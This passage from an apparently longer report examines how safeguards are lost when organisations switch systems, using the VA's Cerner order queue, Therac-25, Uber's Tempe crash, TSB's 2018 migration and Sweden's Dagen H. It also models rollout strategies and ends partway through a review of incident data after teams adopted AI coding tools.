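| June 2021 | The total has passed 11,000, and VA starts checking patients for harm |
| September 2021 | Cerner removes the unmatched locations from the list |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds a warning for doctors |
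| March 2022 | VA staff can list the contents of the queue themselves |

Doctors therefore went 16 months without a warning like the one they had in VistA. The technician reported the problem only because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Patients who expect a scan will often ask about it, but those who don't know about the order or are too ill to follow up will not.

VA's clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and found 149 cases of harm, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up visit in four weeks for a homeless veteran with depression who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the queue and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line with a suicide plan and was hospitalized.

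A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for a treatment appointment, and VA rated the harm as minor. VA OIG noted that the patient was diagnosed with diabetic kidney disease shortly before the appointment. The delay may not have caused the disease, but the case shows how hard it is to rate harm that develops slowly.

### VA's objections and the inspectors' replies

VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, accepted both of the report's recommendations but objected to much of its content. He argued that the queue was a deliberate safety net, because software has to put undeliverable orders somewhere, and that most such orders result from human error. VA OIG replied that the software had accepted doctors' signatures, made the orders look complete and sent them where hospital staff could not see them. VA OIG's argument is stronger, because such a safety net works only if someone knows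 to check it. Remy himself said that VA and Cerner shared the failure to monitor the queue.

He also disputed the count. He said that 8,531 of the roughly 11,000 orders, all for radiology, were not really unfilled because they came from walk-in patients. VA OIG answered that radiology staff still had to deal with each one. The full count correctly measures how many orders went astray, but it overstates how many patients missed care. Radiology staff with special access could find their lost orders in a separate part of the system that a technician had discovered. The other 2,512 orders are probably a better starting point for estimating missed care, although the first losses anyone noticed were scans that patients were still waiting for.

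Accounts also conflicted on who had known about the queue. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop that year as evidence that VA had discussed it before go-live. Cerner's documents named a VA leader as having approved it, but that leader and their supervisor both told VA OIG they had been unaware of it. Cerner's expert on the queue knew of no warning to VA. Other Cerner customers had described trouble with the queue on an online forum as early as 2014. Even if someone at VA approved the setting in a meeting, the Spokane staff who needed to know about it were unaware of it.

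Remy asked for a comparison with unfilled orders in VistA, which VA OIG rejected because VistA did not accept invalid orders. That is a sufficient answer for this kind of error, but valid orders in VistA could also go unscheduled for weeks. Without a baseline, the 149 cases measure the harm from the queue, not the net change in harm from the switch.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the problem was over. In June 2022 the program's director said the queue held 28 orders on average. VA OIG checked that morning and found 522 at six VA facilities. Remy's letter helps explain the gap. It gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone in May, and five as the number of orders in Spokane's queue on the day of the check. If so, nearly all of the 522 were at other sites, most of which had switched only that spring.

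VA OIG recommended that VA review why Cerner had not told it about the queue, and later closed this recommendation as not implemented. It closed its other recommendation, to evaluate the queue itself, as implemented in February 2023.

### A defect that belongs to the transition window

Under the test for hybrid-specific failures, the unknown queue counts as a defect of the new tool rather than a hybrid failure. The doctor could not have signed the order in VistA, but the new system would have lost orders whenever a doctor chose an unmatched location, even if it had been the only system in use.

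The first 2,000 lost orders complicate this a little. They were radiology orders that staff were copying by hand from VistA into the new system only because of the changeover. Staff also had to re-enter an order for compression socks for a veteran with swollen legs, which was still waiting in VistA at go-live. They re-entered it in December, the new system lost it, and the veteran needed urgent care the following May. But the new system also lost orders that doctors entered directly, so copying made the failure more common but wasn't required for it.

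This was still a transition problem, because it was worst in the first months and then shrank. Spokane's queue averaged 1,221 orders in December 2020 and 28 in May 2022. A VA briefing predicted that every new site would need to watch its queue for at least a year after go-live.

Doctors had also learned from VistA that if they could sign an order, it was valid. The new system's check was for somebody to go through the queue each day and re-enter the orders, which Cerner's established customers did routinely. Spokane lost the old check on the first day and had no reliable version of the new one for months. Most of the harm came from that gap, so it was a problem of the changeover, even though the queue itself is permanent.

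### The Therac-25 and the fuses that blew

Unlike VA, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) knew it was removing a safeguard when it designed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, but it did not know how much depended on that safeguard. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the case from lawsuits and regulators' files. AECL had helped build two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to equipment that could also work without one. These machines kept their *hardware interlocks*, circuits and mechanical devices that prevent the beam from turning on in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer, reused some of the older software and decided to leave out some of the interlocks.

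AECL left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the machine, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

Two of these accidents happened at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which need a much stronger beam. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed it to "e" for electrons and quickly confirmed the other settings. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction typed during that time. The beam kept its X-ray settings while the equipment in its path moved to the position for electrons.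 The first patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180 and died five months later. The second died within three weeks.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam when the error occurred. Leveson and Turner report that at a University of Chicago center that used a Therac-20 for teaching, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students started, then not at all for months. People took this for a nuisance. After the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, the center's physicist found by experiment that certain ways of editing the settings blew the fuses. The older software had seemed safe partly because the hardware caught its mistakes, and AECL reused it in the Therac-25 without that protection.

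A new tool can cause serious harm long after the first weeks. The Tyler machine had been in use for two years and had treated more than 500 patients before the error appeared. The error occurred only when someone edited the settings quickly. The operator was quick because she had done it so often, so a beginner would have been less likely to trigger it. A hospital that ended its extra checks after a year because it had seen no rise in incidents would have stopped them before the danger appeared.

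Smaller checks had also lapsed. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so when it stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", the operator pressed the key to continue, as usual. She could not see or hear the first patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken that day. The machine fired again as he was getting up from the table. Three weeks later the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the second patient moaning and rushed in. A working intercom could not have prevented the first dose in either case, but it may have prevented a repeat.

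According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's 1987 repairs added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one dangerous pulse, independently of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a later retrospective, Leveson warned that software often also controls the hardware backups that manufacturers still use.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator, distracted throughout the trip, failed to watch the road. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reports that she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, the last time for five of the final six seconds.

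Uber had recently removed two other protections. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the weeks before the crash, The Verge (2019) reports. It had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*. When old and new equipment can interfere with each other, removing the old part is often safer, as the Knight Capital case suggests. Here, doing so also removed a working safeguard, which Uber needed to replace with something equally good.

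In an invented example, an operator misses 1 dangerous situation in 100, a second operator misses 1 in 10 of those, and automatic braking fails to prevent 1 in 5 of the ones both operators miss. All three fail together once in 5,000 situations, while the operator alone fails once in 100, or 50 times as often. The true difference would be smaller because real checks are less independent than this. Two people in the same car may both be bored, for example. Because dangerous situations are rare, a company could drive for weeks with one check left and notice no change.

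Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 370 feet away at 45 miles per hour. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it started tracking her again as if she were new. An alert driver on a dry road can stop from that speed in roughly 200 feet, though at night a person might have seen her later than the sensors did. A second operator might not have seen her either, but might well have noticed that the first was not watching the road. The Verge reports that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no manager responsible for assessing risks, so no one was responsible for assessing what the second operator had contributed.

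### Staff time as a safeguard

Many informal checks depend on people having a few minutes to spare. Suppose a nurse has seven hours of tasks in an eight-hour shift and uses the remaining hour to reread charts and call the pharmacy about odd doses. If new software makes each task take 15% longer, the tasks will fill just over eight hours. The nurse will still give the medicines, because someone would notice a missed dose, but will stop rereading charts because nobody asked for it.

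Extra work at Spokane came from several sources. Users filed more than 38,700 requests for technical help in the first five months, or about 240 a day, Case told Congress in July 2022. About 100 patients a day came in for help with prescriptions, roughly five times as many as before, according to one staff member. Reviewing the orders from the unknown queue for harm and acting on them took about 1,050 hours, or about 50 minutes per order.

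Staff also had to do by hand tasks that VistA had done automatically. VA OIG's *Care Coordination Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022) describes several differences in how the two systems handled routine events.

| Event | VistA | New system in its first months |
|---|---|---|
| A referral to a specialist arrives | Automatic alert | Staff have to set up a list and check it |
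| Someone cancels a referral | Automatic alert | Sometimes no notice to the doctor who made it |
| A link to a video appointment goes to a dead email address | Scheduler gets an error and can arrange a phone call | No warning |
| A doctor asks what happened to a referral | Dated record of each action and who took it | Current status only, according to one manager |

VA OIG rejected the complaint that staff had no way to track referrals, because the new system had a tracking tool. Both the old and new systems could track referrals, but a nurse manager called the new tool "a pull system", meaning that staff saw a referral only if they looked for it.

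Staff therefore started emailing, calling or messaging colleagues to confirm that referrals and laboratory orders had arrived. One manager said that some doctors now needed more than an hour for tasks that used to take 15 to 20 minutes. These *workarounds*, informal ways of getting past a system's limits, restored the lost check only while people remembered to use them, and VA OIG considered them too inconsistent to rely on. It examined four patients whose care had been delayed by referral errors and found that none had suffered lasting clinical effects, so what was lost in these cases was mostly time.

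A workaround can also be unsafe because another check is missing. At some clinics, doctors had ordered patients' regular injections weeks ahead in VistA. The new system canceled these orders without notice, according to VA OIG's *Medication Management Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022). When patients arrived, nurses entered the orders themselves for a doctor to approve. But if a nurse entered several orders together, the software held only the first for approval and let the others through. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they could allow a patient to receive a drug that no doctor had approved that day.

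Workarounds also hide problems from the people who could fix them. Cerner's support staff had no copy of Spokane's system to reproduce faults on, and they sometimes closed requests without solving them. Some hospital staff then stopped filing requests and devised their own workarounds. A fall in requests, like a fall in incident reports, therefore did not prove that the system had improved. The hospital had few other measures, because the new system did not supply many of its usual figures on safety and waiting times, and managers sometimes had to estimate them.

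Training also takes up spare time. At Spokane, the formal training did not cover the referral tool because VA did not decide to include the tool until July 2020, three months before go-live. Some departments wrote their own instructions. Case said the training also failed to explain the reasons for the steps. Staff who know only the steps have little to guide them when a screen looks different from the one they practiced on, and they cannot easily tell which steps are safe to skip on a busy day.

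Training remains in dispute at VA. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio (November 2026) reported a former Oracle employee's allegation that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. Her claim alone does not establish how the newer sites are doing. People outside hospitals can face the same time pressure, including those who review the output of AI tools.

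### Finding the checks before removing them

An organization can find some unwritten checks before go-live by deliberately making mistakes in both the old and new systems. At Spokane, testers could have placed one order for each location on the new system's drop-down list and asked the receiving department whether it had arrived. Entering the invalid ones in VistA would have produced a warning each time, a difference that tests using only correct orders cannot reveal.

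Records of when the old safeguards acted are also useful. In Chicago, the number of blown fuses roughly showed how often an interlock had stopped the machine. A safeguard that acts three times a week is clearly catching something, and engineers should find out what before they remove it. Even a safeguard that has never acted might still matter in a rare disaster. Leveson and Turner advise designers to record the reasons for their decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident.

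That advice does not help with checks that nobody designed, such as the radiology clerk's glance at a form. To find those, someone has to watch staff work and ask what they do when something they expected does not arrive.

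## Switching in one day, in stages or with both systems running

After an organization lists the checks in its old way of working, it has to decide how to move the work to the new system. A hospital with ten wards can switch them all to new software on the same morning (a *one-day switch*), switch them in stages (a *staged rollout*), or run the old and new systems together for a few weeks (*parallel running*).

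### The case for each strategy

The main argument for a one-day switch is that it shortens the time spent in a hybrid workflow, the only setting in which a failure like the repeated dose of blood thinner can happen. This assumes that the hybrid workflow is the greatest danger. If the new system has a serious undiscovered defect, a one-day switch exposes every ward to it at once. The argument also assumes that the hybrid workflow ends on the day of the switch, but a hospital whose wards all switch on Monday still receives patients with paper notes from elsewhere.

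A one-day switch also avoids the cost of building temporary links between the systems and training staff twice. People generally consider a single event the fastest, cheapest and least complex way to migrate, according to ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019). That comparison leaves out the cost of a failure and can leave out the cost of support. If each ward needs eight experienced helpers in its first week, ten wards switching together need 80. A staged rollout can send the same eight people to each ward in turn, and they will know more each time.

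The study of 17 US hospitals that each switched in a single day found no significant rise in deaths, so switching this way is not reckless in itself. But the study did not compare these hospitals with ones that switched in stages.

A staged rollout is meant to reveal defects at the first site, while only a few people are exposed to them. That works if the first site resembles the rest. A ward with good, eager staff may cope with a fault that a busier ward could not, and some faults appear only when many sites use the system together. The organization must also be willing to stop. If the dates for the next sites are fixed, managers may treat early trouble as normal and carry on. Knight Capital installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but this did not reveal the fault because no orders that could trigger it arrived until the last day.

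An organization that switches in stages also has to be able to tolerate the hybrid workflow until the rollout ends. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is now switching its hospitals in waves, and until it finishes, veterans will keep moving between hospitals on different record systems.

Running both systems in parallel lets staff compare their answers before anyone relies on the new one, and it keeps the old system up to date as a fallback. The comparison is useful only if staff have time to do it. Suppose a ward handles 1,000 orders a month and entering each order a second time takes two minutes. The extra entry alone would take about 33 hours a month, some of which nurses would otherwise have spent rereading charts.

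Many of the disagreements will also be false alarms. If staff miscopy 1 order in 100, the ward will find ten disagreements a month that the new system did not cause. If the software gets two orders wrong in the same month, ten of the twelve disagreements will be copying mistakes, and staff may start to dismiss them all. Matching orders can still be wrong, because a doctor who chooses the wrong dose will enter it in both systems.

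Until someone settles a disagreement between the old and new systems, the ward has conflicting answers about a patient who needs a drug now, so the hospital has to say in advance which system staff should follow. Shadow mode avoids much of this trouble because staff always follow the old system and a computer can often copy the data to the new one. But people behave differently when what they do on the new screen has no consequences, so shadow mode gives little warning about beginners' mistakes or checks lost in the switch.

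### A model of the choice

A simple model makes it easier to see what the choice between a one-day switch and a staged rollout depends on. Suppose an organization has N sites and the new system has an unknown defect that causes h errors per site per day. The organization needs D days to find and fix it. Mixing old and new work during a staged rollout causes s errors a day across the whole organization, and the rollout lasts T days. Then:

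One-day switch = N × h × D

Staged rollout = h × D + s × T

The second formula holds only if the organization fixes the defect before the next site starts. For ten sites, four errors per site per day, five days to fix the defect and a 90-day rollout, the results are:

| Strategy | Calculation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One-day switch | 10 × 4 × 5 | 200 |
| Staged rollout with 1 hybrid error a day | 4 × 5 + 1 × 90 | 110 |
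| Staged rollout with 3 hybrid errors a day | 4 × 5 + 3 × 90 | 290 |

The two strategies lead to the same number of errors when s = (N − 1) × h × D ÷ T, which is two errors a day here. Halving the length of the rollout doubles this threshold to four. So a hospital that stages its rollout has a strong reason to keep it short, as long as it leaves enough time to fix the problems found in the first ward.

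The formulas apply only if the new system has a serious defect, which is less certain than the hybrid errors, which are nearly sure to happen. If the chance of a serious defect is p, the expected number of errors is p × 200 for the one-day switch and p × 20 + 90s for the staged rollout, where s is the number of hybrid errors a day. With one hybrid error a day, the two strategies are equal at p = 0.5, and the one-day switch is better on average when p is lower. The case for switching in one day is therefore stronger if the new system has already worked for years somewhere very similar.

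Some defects appear only under heavy use. If the fault in the example appears when the sixth ward joins, it affects six wards for five days and causes 120 errors. Even with one hybrid error a day, the staged total then rises to 210, slightly more than the total for the one-day switch.

The model also needs to count the errors caused by the extra work of running both systems. If double entry causes one additional error per ward per day, two weeks of it on all ten wards would cause 140 errors, and two errors per ward per day would cause 280. Running both systems for two weeks on one ward, then switching everyone in one day, would cause only 14 at the lower rate. This option looks best by far only because the model assumes that two weeks on one ward will expose the defect.

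In the model, 200 errors in a week are also no worse than 200 spread over three months. In practice, ten wards with problems at once compete for the same pharmacists and support staff, so errors on each ward may rise and the problems may take longer to fix. A British bank's failed migration in 2018 shows how quickly this can happen.

### TSB's migration weekend

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform, Proteo, which it expected would save about £160 million a year. Over the weekend of April 20 to 22, 2018, TSB moved most of its operations and customer data to the new platform.

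Every account balance arrived correctly, but many customers could not access their money. On Monday, April 23, customers tried to log in about 900,000 times, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British banks treat customers. Only about 10% of attempts on the website worked, while the success rate on the mobile app rose from about 65% to 80% during the day. Of the payments customers then tried to make, 59% on the website and 48% on the app failed. According to the consumer organization Which? (2018), up to 1.9 million customers could not use their accounts online or by app.

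The failures also affected TSB's phone lines and branches. Customers who could not log in phoned, and those who got into the queue waited about 90 minutes. About 70% of them gave up. TSB had planned for up to 50% more calls than usual, but a configuration fault left it with only about a quarter of its phone lines. Other customers went to branches, where staff could not use card readers or print withdrawal slips.

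Moving a smaller group first might have kept the damage within what TSB had planned for. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 customer in 200 phones the bank on a normal day, and that a lockout makes 1 in 20 of those affected phone as well. If TSB had moved 5% of its customers first, the extra calls would have been half the normal volume, just within its allowance. With everyone moved, they would have been ten times the normal volume. The same logic applies to branches and complaints staff.

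TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in redress and did not return to normal working until December 10, more than seven months after the switch. ITPro reports that attempted fraud peaked at 70 times its usual level as criminals exploited the confusion. TSB put its total cost at £330 million, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*.

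### What TSB's testing missed

The new platform ran in two data centers, and each could handle a customer's whole visit. A device called a load balancer was supposed to send each customer to one center and keep them there. It was misconfigured, so a customer could log in at one center and have the next request go to the other, which had no record of the login. The customer then saw a message such as "your session has expired".

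Performance testing, which checks how a system copes with many users at once, might have exposed the fault. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks' financial soundness, explains why it did not. In late February 2018 TSB decided to test both centers together, as customers would use them. It then accepted a proposal from Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, to test only one. TSB reasoned that if one center could carry the load, two would do so easily. This reasoning was sound for capacity, but testing one center could not show whether the two would work together.

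TSB had another reason to test only one center. It had already moved some services, including cash machines and mortgages, and testing both centers would have taken the cash machines offline for three to four hours. Moving some services early therefore made the rest harder to test. TSB avoided that planned outage but later had days of unplanned ones. The managers who decided to test only one center saw it as a technical matter, and nobody reported it to the board as a risk.

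The Financial Conduct Authority thought the fuller test would probably have found the fault, while the Prudential Regulation Authority said only that TSB had lost an opportunity to find some of the configuration problems. Either way, the pilot with staff was no substitute. TSB (2019) pointed out that more than 1,600 employees had tried the platform before the launch, but that is about 1 for every 3,000 customers. The pilot was a good way to check whether a payment screen worked, but it could reveal little about what would happen when hundreds of thousands of people logged in.

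### Was it a one-day switch?

In November 2019, TSB's board published an independent review that the bank had commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May. According to Tech Monitor, the review concluded that TSB had not thought enough about whether migrating largely in a single event was the right choice, and that the board had not discussed it in substance. TSB replied that it had migrated in stages, beginning with cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app.

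Both descriptions are accurate, because TSB staged the move by function but not by customer. Moving one function at a time can reveal faults in that function, but it does not limit how many customers suffer when the main system moves, since they all move on the same weekend.

TSB had reasons for not moving its customers in stages. If it had moved one product at a time, someone with a current account and a mortgage could not have seen both in one place. Running two platforms would also have cost more, and TSB believed that Lloyds would resist a staged approach. The first reason is weaker for customers with only one account, whom TSB could in principle have moved first, but TSB would still have needed Lloyds to keep serving the others.

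Sabadell's record had also made switching in a single weekend look safer than it was. It had already moved seven banks onto Proteo, but those migrations used a platform that was already running or one whose functions had hardly changed. TSB's version needed 221 applications, of which only 69 already existed in Proteo. In terms of the model, the chance of an unknown defect was much higher for TSB than in the earlier migrations, where it had been low and the method had worked.

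The early stages had given some warning. Services that moved in 2017 suffered outages and slow repairs, but TSB treated these as normal dips in service and expected the platform to mature before the main weekend. The schedule also made it harder to stop, because TSB had agreed dates in April and May with other organizations, and the Prudential Regulation Authority thought that missing both would mean waiting until at least August. A bank that moves everyone at once may therefore face months of delay if it postpones, whereas a hospital that stages its rollout can often delay one ward by a week.

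Testing ended only the day before the board decided to proceed. The review counted 4,424 known defects still open at launch. TSB counted a similar number but said that only 98 applied to the migration. Slaughter and May rejected its reasons for excluding the rest. Whichever side was right, fixing every known defect would not have prevented the worst of the lockout, because TSB had not found the load balancer fault before the launch.

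In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The Bank of England also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, about £81,600, partly because he had assured the board that SABIS was ready without properly considering whether to investigate further.

Santander bought TSB in April 2026, taking on about 4 million customers, and expects to move them gradually to its own systems in late 2027, according to Economía Digital's *Santander UK inicia el proceso para transferir el negocio de TSB* (2026). Santander's systems already serve millions of British customers, so an unknown defect is less likely than it was in TSB's 2018 migration.

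### Sweden's change of sides

For some changes, any mixture of old and new is intolerable. On September 3, 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, as its mainland neighbors already did. It could not have done this in stages, with some drivers keeping right while others kept left. In the model, s would have been so large that only a T close to zero was acceptable.

Sweden stopped traffic to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. The government banned non-essential vehicles from the roads between 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. on a Sunday, according to Wikipedia's *Dagen H*. At 4:50 all remaining vehicles had to stop, move carefully to the right-hand side and stop again until 5:00. A bank can similarly close its services for a weekend, but a hospital can't send its patients away while it changes systems.

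Sweden's new system was also far better known than TSB's. Drivers elsewhere in Europe had kept to the right for decades, so the rule itself was unlikely to cause unexpected problems. The uncertainty was about Swedish roads and drivers' habits. MoneyWeek's *Sweden switches to driving on right-hand side of the road* reports that workers redesigned junctions and put up 360,000 new signs. A large publicity campaign prepared the public. Planners also found that practicing in advance could do more harm than good, because drivers who learned to keep right and then returned to left-hand roads might mix up the two.

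Accidents did not spike. The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011) gives 125 reported accidents for the first Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and no deaths attributed to the switch. One day's count is weak evidence, particularly as some people may have stayed off the roads. MoneyWeek gives more persuasive evidence over a longer period, reporting that the accident rate fell and insurance claims dropped by 40%, returning to their previous level after two years.

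The most likely explanation is that drivers were unusually careful until the new side felt normal. If so, the benefit came from the change itself, not from driving on the right. Anyone who judged the new rule by its first few months would have wrongly credited it with a lasting improvement. A hospital can make the same mistake if it measures errors while extra support staff are still on the wards.

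Sweden's success is a poor guide to changes whose dangers are harder to see. Drivers knew that forgetting the new rule could kill them, and an oncoming car made the mistake obvious at once. A doctor whose order goes to a queue that nobody monitors gets no such warning and has no reason to take extra care.

### When going back is possible

Rollback, which many plans count on whichever strategy the organization chooses, works only if the old system is still running, staff can still use it, and the organization can carry back everything people have entered since go-live. Anything outside the system that changed along with it must also change back. Knight Capital overlooked this when it removed its new code while orders for that code kept arriving.

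TSB could return to its old platform only for a short time. On April 12, ten days before launch, it gave Lloyds formal notice that it was leaving, which ended its right to use a copy of the old platform instead of the new one. Once the customer data had moved, TSB had very little time before Lloyds's systems were disabled for it. The first complaints came on Sunday evening, and by then going back was essentially impossible.

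Even if the old platform had stayed on, returning to it would have meant finding and re-entering every payment made since the switch, while more were arriving. Suppose a customer had £500 on Friday night and spent £50 on groceries through the new system on Monday. If the bank returned to Friday's copy on Tuesday, her balance would show £500 again, even though the shop had its money. If the bank missed some payments, customers could spend money they no longer had. If it entered others twice, balances would be too low and rent payments could fail.

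When a ward goes back to paper, a nurse with a blank chart may repeat doses that are recorded only in the software. A rollback is therefore a second changeover, with its own failures caused by splitting records between paper and software, and staff have to carry it out when they are already tired and short of time.

Going back to the old system takes more work the longer the new one has been in use. A ward with 1,000 orders a month would have to re-enter about 33 orders after one day, which takes just over an hour at two minutes each. After two weeks, it would have about 470 orders to re-enter, taking more than 15 hours, not counting the time to copy the record of doses given. Re-entering two weeks of orders for the whole ten-ward hospital would take more than 150 hours. A staged rollout limits this work because at first only one ward has records to move back.

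An organization can keep the option of returning to its old system by running both systems in parallel or by automatically copying each new entry into the old one. Parallel running requires staff to do the work twice, while automatic copying takes less work but depends on a link between the systems that can fail. Either way, someone has to check regularly that the old records are complete. Otherwise, staff could return to a system that looks current but is missing allergies recorded the week before.

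Rollback is safe only for a limited time, so the plan should state when that time ends and who can order a rollback. The stop rule needs to work before then. A rule based on a month of error counts can't trigger a rollback that is safe for only three days, though it can still halt the switch at the next site. Serious faults may also take longer to appear than rollback can reasonably be kept possible.

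Once an organization can no longer safely return to its old system, it can only repair the new one while people use it. TSB had not prepared for a long repair. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, TSB's incident instructions covered only the first 48 hours, and its rehearsals assumed that staff would solve problems within a few days. An organization that can't go back needs enough people in place before go-live to keep a manual fallback running for weeks.

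## Incident rates in organizations that adopted AI tools

TSB moved its customers over one weekend, but organizations often adopt AI tools gradually, with some staff starting months before others and many using them more over time. Researchers studying whether incidents rise therefore often have to compare light use with heavy use, which is harder than comparing the weeks before and after a switch. Software teams have the best data, because their systems record every edit to the code, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it.

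### How software teams count failures

Suppose a programmer wants to correct how an online shop calculates delivery charges. She edits her own copy of the code and submits the edits as one change, called a *pull request*. In a *review*, a colleague reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, the programmer merges it into the team's shared code, and the team releases it to customers, often together with other changes. If customers can no longer pay after the release, the team has an incident. It can *revert* the change, which restores the earlier code, or write another change to fix the fault.

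The *change failure rate* is the share of releases that make the service worse for users. It depends on how many merged changes go into each release. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking something, a release with five changes fails about 4.9% of the time, and a release with ten fails about 9.6% of the time. A team that uses AI to merge twice as many changes but still releases once a week will see its change failure rate nearly double, even though each change is as safe as before.

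### Google's survey of developers

DORA, a Google research program on how teams build and release software, has made the change failure rate a standard measure. For the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals worldwide. Those who used AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning more failed releases and unplanned repairs. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that, of ten outcomes examined, only individual effectiveness had a stronger association with AI use than instability did.

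*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that the previous year's survey also linked AI use to less stable software. Unlike the later survey, it linked AI use to slower delivery.

A survey of this size can show that a pattern holds across many kinds of company, but not that AI caused it. A company in a hurry might push its staff to use AI and also skip tests, and its releases would then fail more often with or without AI. The respondents also judged their own teams, and people who distrust AI code may notice its failures more. Each person answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether incidents spike during the transition. That would require following teams from their first month with AI to their second year.

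DORA reports effects in standard deviations, which are hard to translate into incidents. If heavier AI use is associated with an instability score 0.1 standard deviations higher, a team that had been in the middle would be less stable than about 54% of teams. That is a small shift for one team, but it could add up to many failures across an industry.

DORA's 2026 report, which relies on the 2025 survey, describes the rise in instability as temporary, part of a "J-Curve" in which performance dips while staff learn and then climbs above its old level. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise to see speed improve before stability. The instability may turn out to be temporary, but that is a forecast based on earlier technologies.

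The same report includes a calculator example in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. The figures in the example are assumptions, not findings, and DORA invites companies to replace them with their own. The company goes from 50 releases a year with 2.5 failures to 56 releases with about 3.4. If each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost about $344,000 a year.

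### Incidents per merged change at Faros' customers

The most alarming figure comes from Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. Faros AI sells software that measures the work of engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about effects they are not measuring. But its data come from the systems in which teams write code and log incidents, which is an advantage over a survey. For each team, the report compares the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most.

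| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Changes merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per merged change | +242.7% |

Faros interprets the last row to mean that the probability of an incident per merged change more than tripled. But the ratio divides all incidents by all merged changes, whether or not those changes caused the incidents. An incident can come from a change merged a year ago, a broken server or a surge in visitors, and one bad change can cause several incidents. A team with 20 merged changes and 30 incidents in a month would have a ratio of 1.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. Estimating the probability would require tracing each incident to its cause and calculating the share of changes that caused at least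 one.

The ratio of incidents to changes also depends on how much work goes into each change. If programmers put the same edits into fewer, larger changes, the ratio will rise even if the number of incidents stays the same. Changes did get larger, and Faros plans to examine in later editions how much of the deterioration this explains.

The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Faros' other figures. If monthly incidents rise by 57.9% and merged changes by 16.2%, incidents per change should rise by about 36%. Merged changes are counted per developer, so the increase could be larger if the number of developers fell, but the fall would have to be very large to explain the ratio. Averaging could explain more of the difference, because small teams with few incidents can dominate an average of teams' increases. Suppose one team merges 1,000 changes a month and has 10 incidents, both before and after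 adopting AI. Another merges 10 changes, and its incidents rise from 1 to 7. The two teams' ratios rise by an average of 300%, but their total incidents rise by 55%, from 11 to 17.

The rise in monthly incidents is therefore a better guide to what users experienced, though it may not be entirely due to AI. Most teams use AI more over time, so the quarters with the most AI use will mostly be recent. If companies also gained customers or started logging minor incidents during those two years, the resulting rise in incidents would look like an effect of AI. Faros published only measures with a statistically significant correlation to AI use, which leaves out any that stayed flat.

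### A company that ordered its engineers to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage at one mid-sized business software company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year by using AI. The company provided the records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026, but had no part in the analysis.

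Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise was due to AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as Barnett and colleagues did for hospitals, but with a separate starting date for each developer. The controls were coworkers whose AI use did not change. They estimated that AI increased changes per developer by a factor of about 1.5. Other things that affected everyone may account for the rest, including AI tools that reached the whole company at once.

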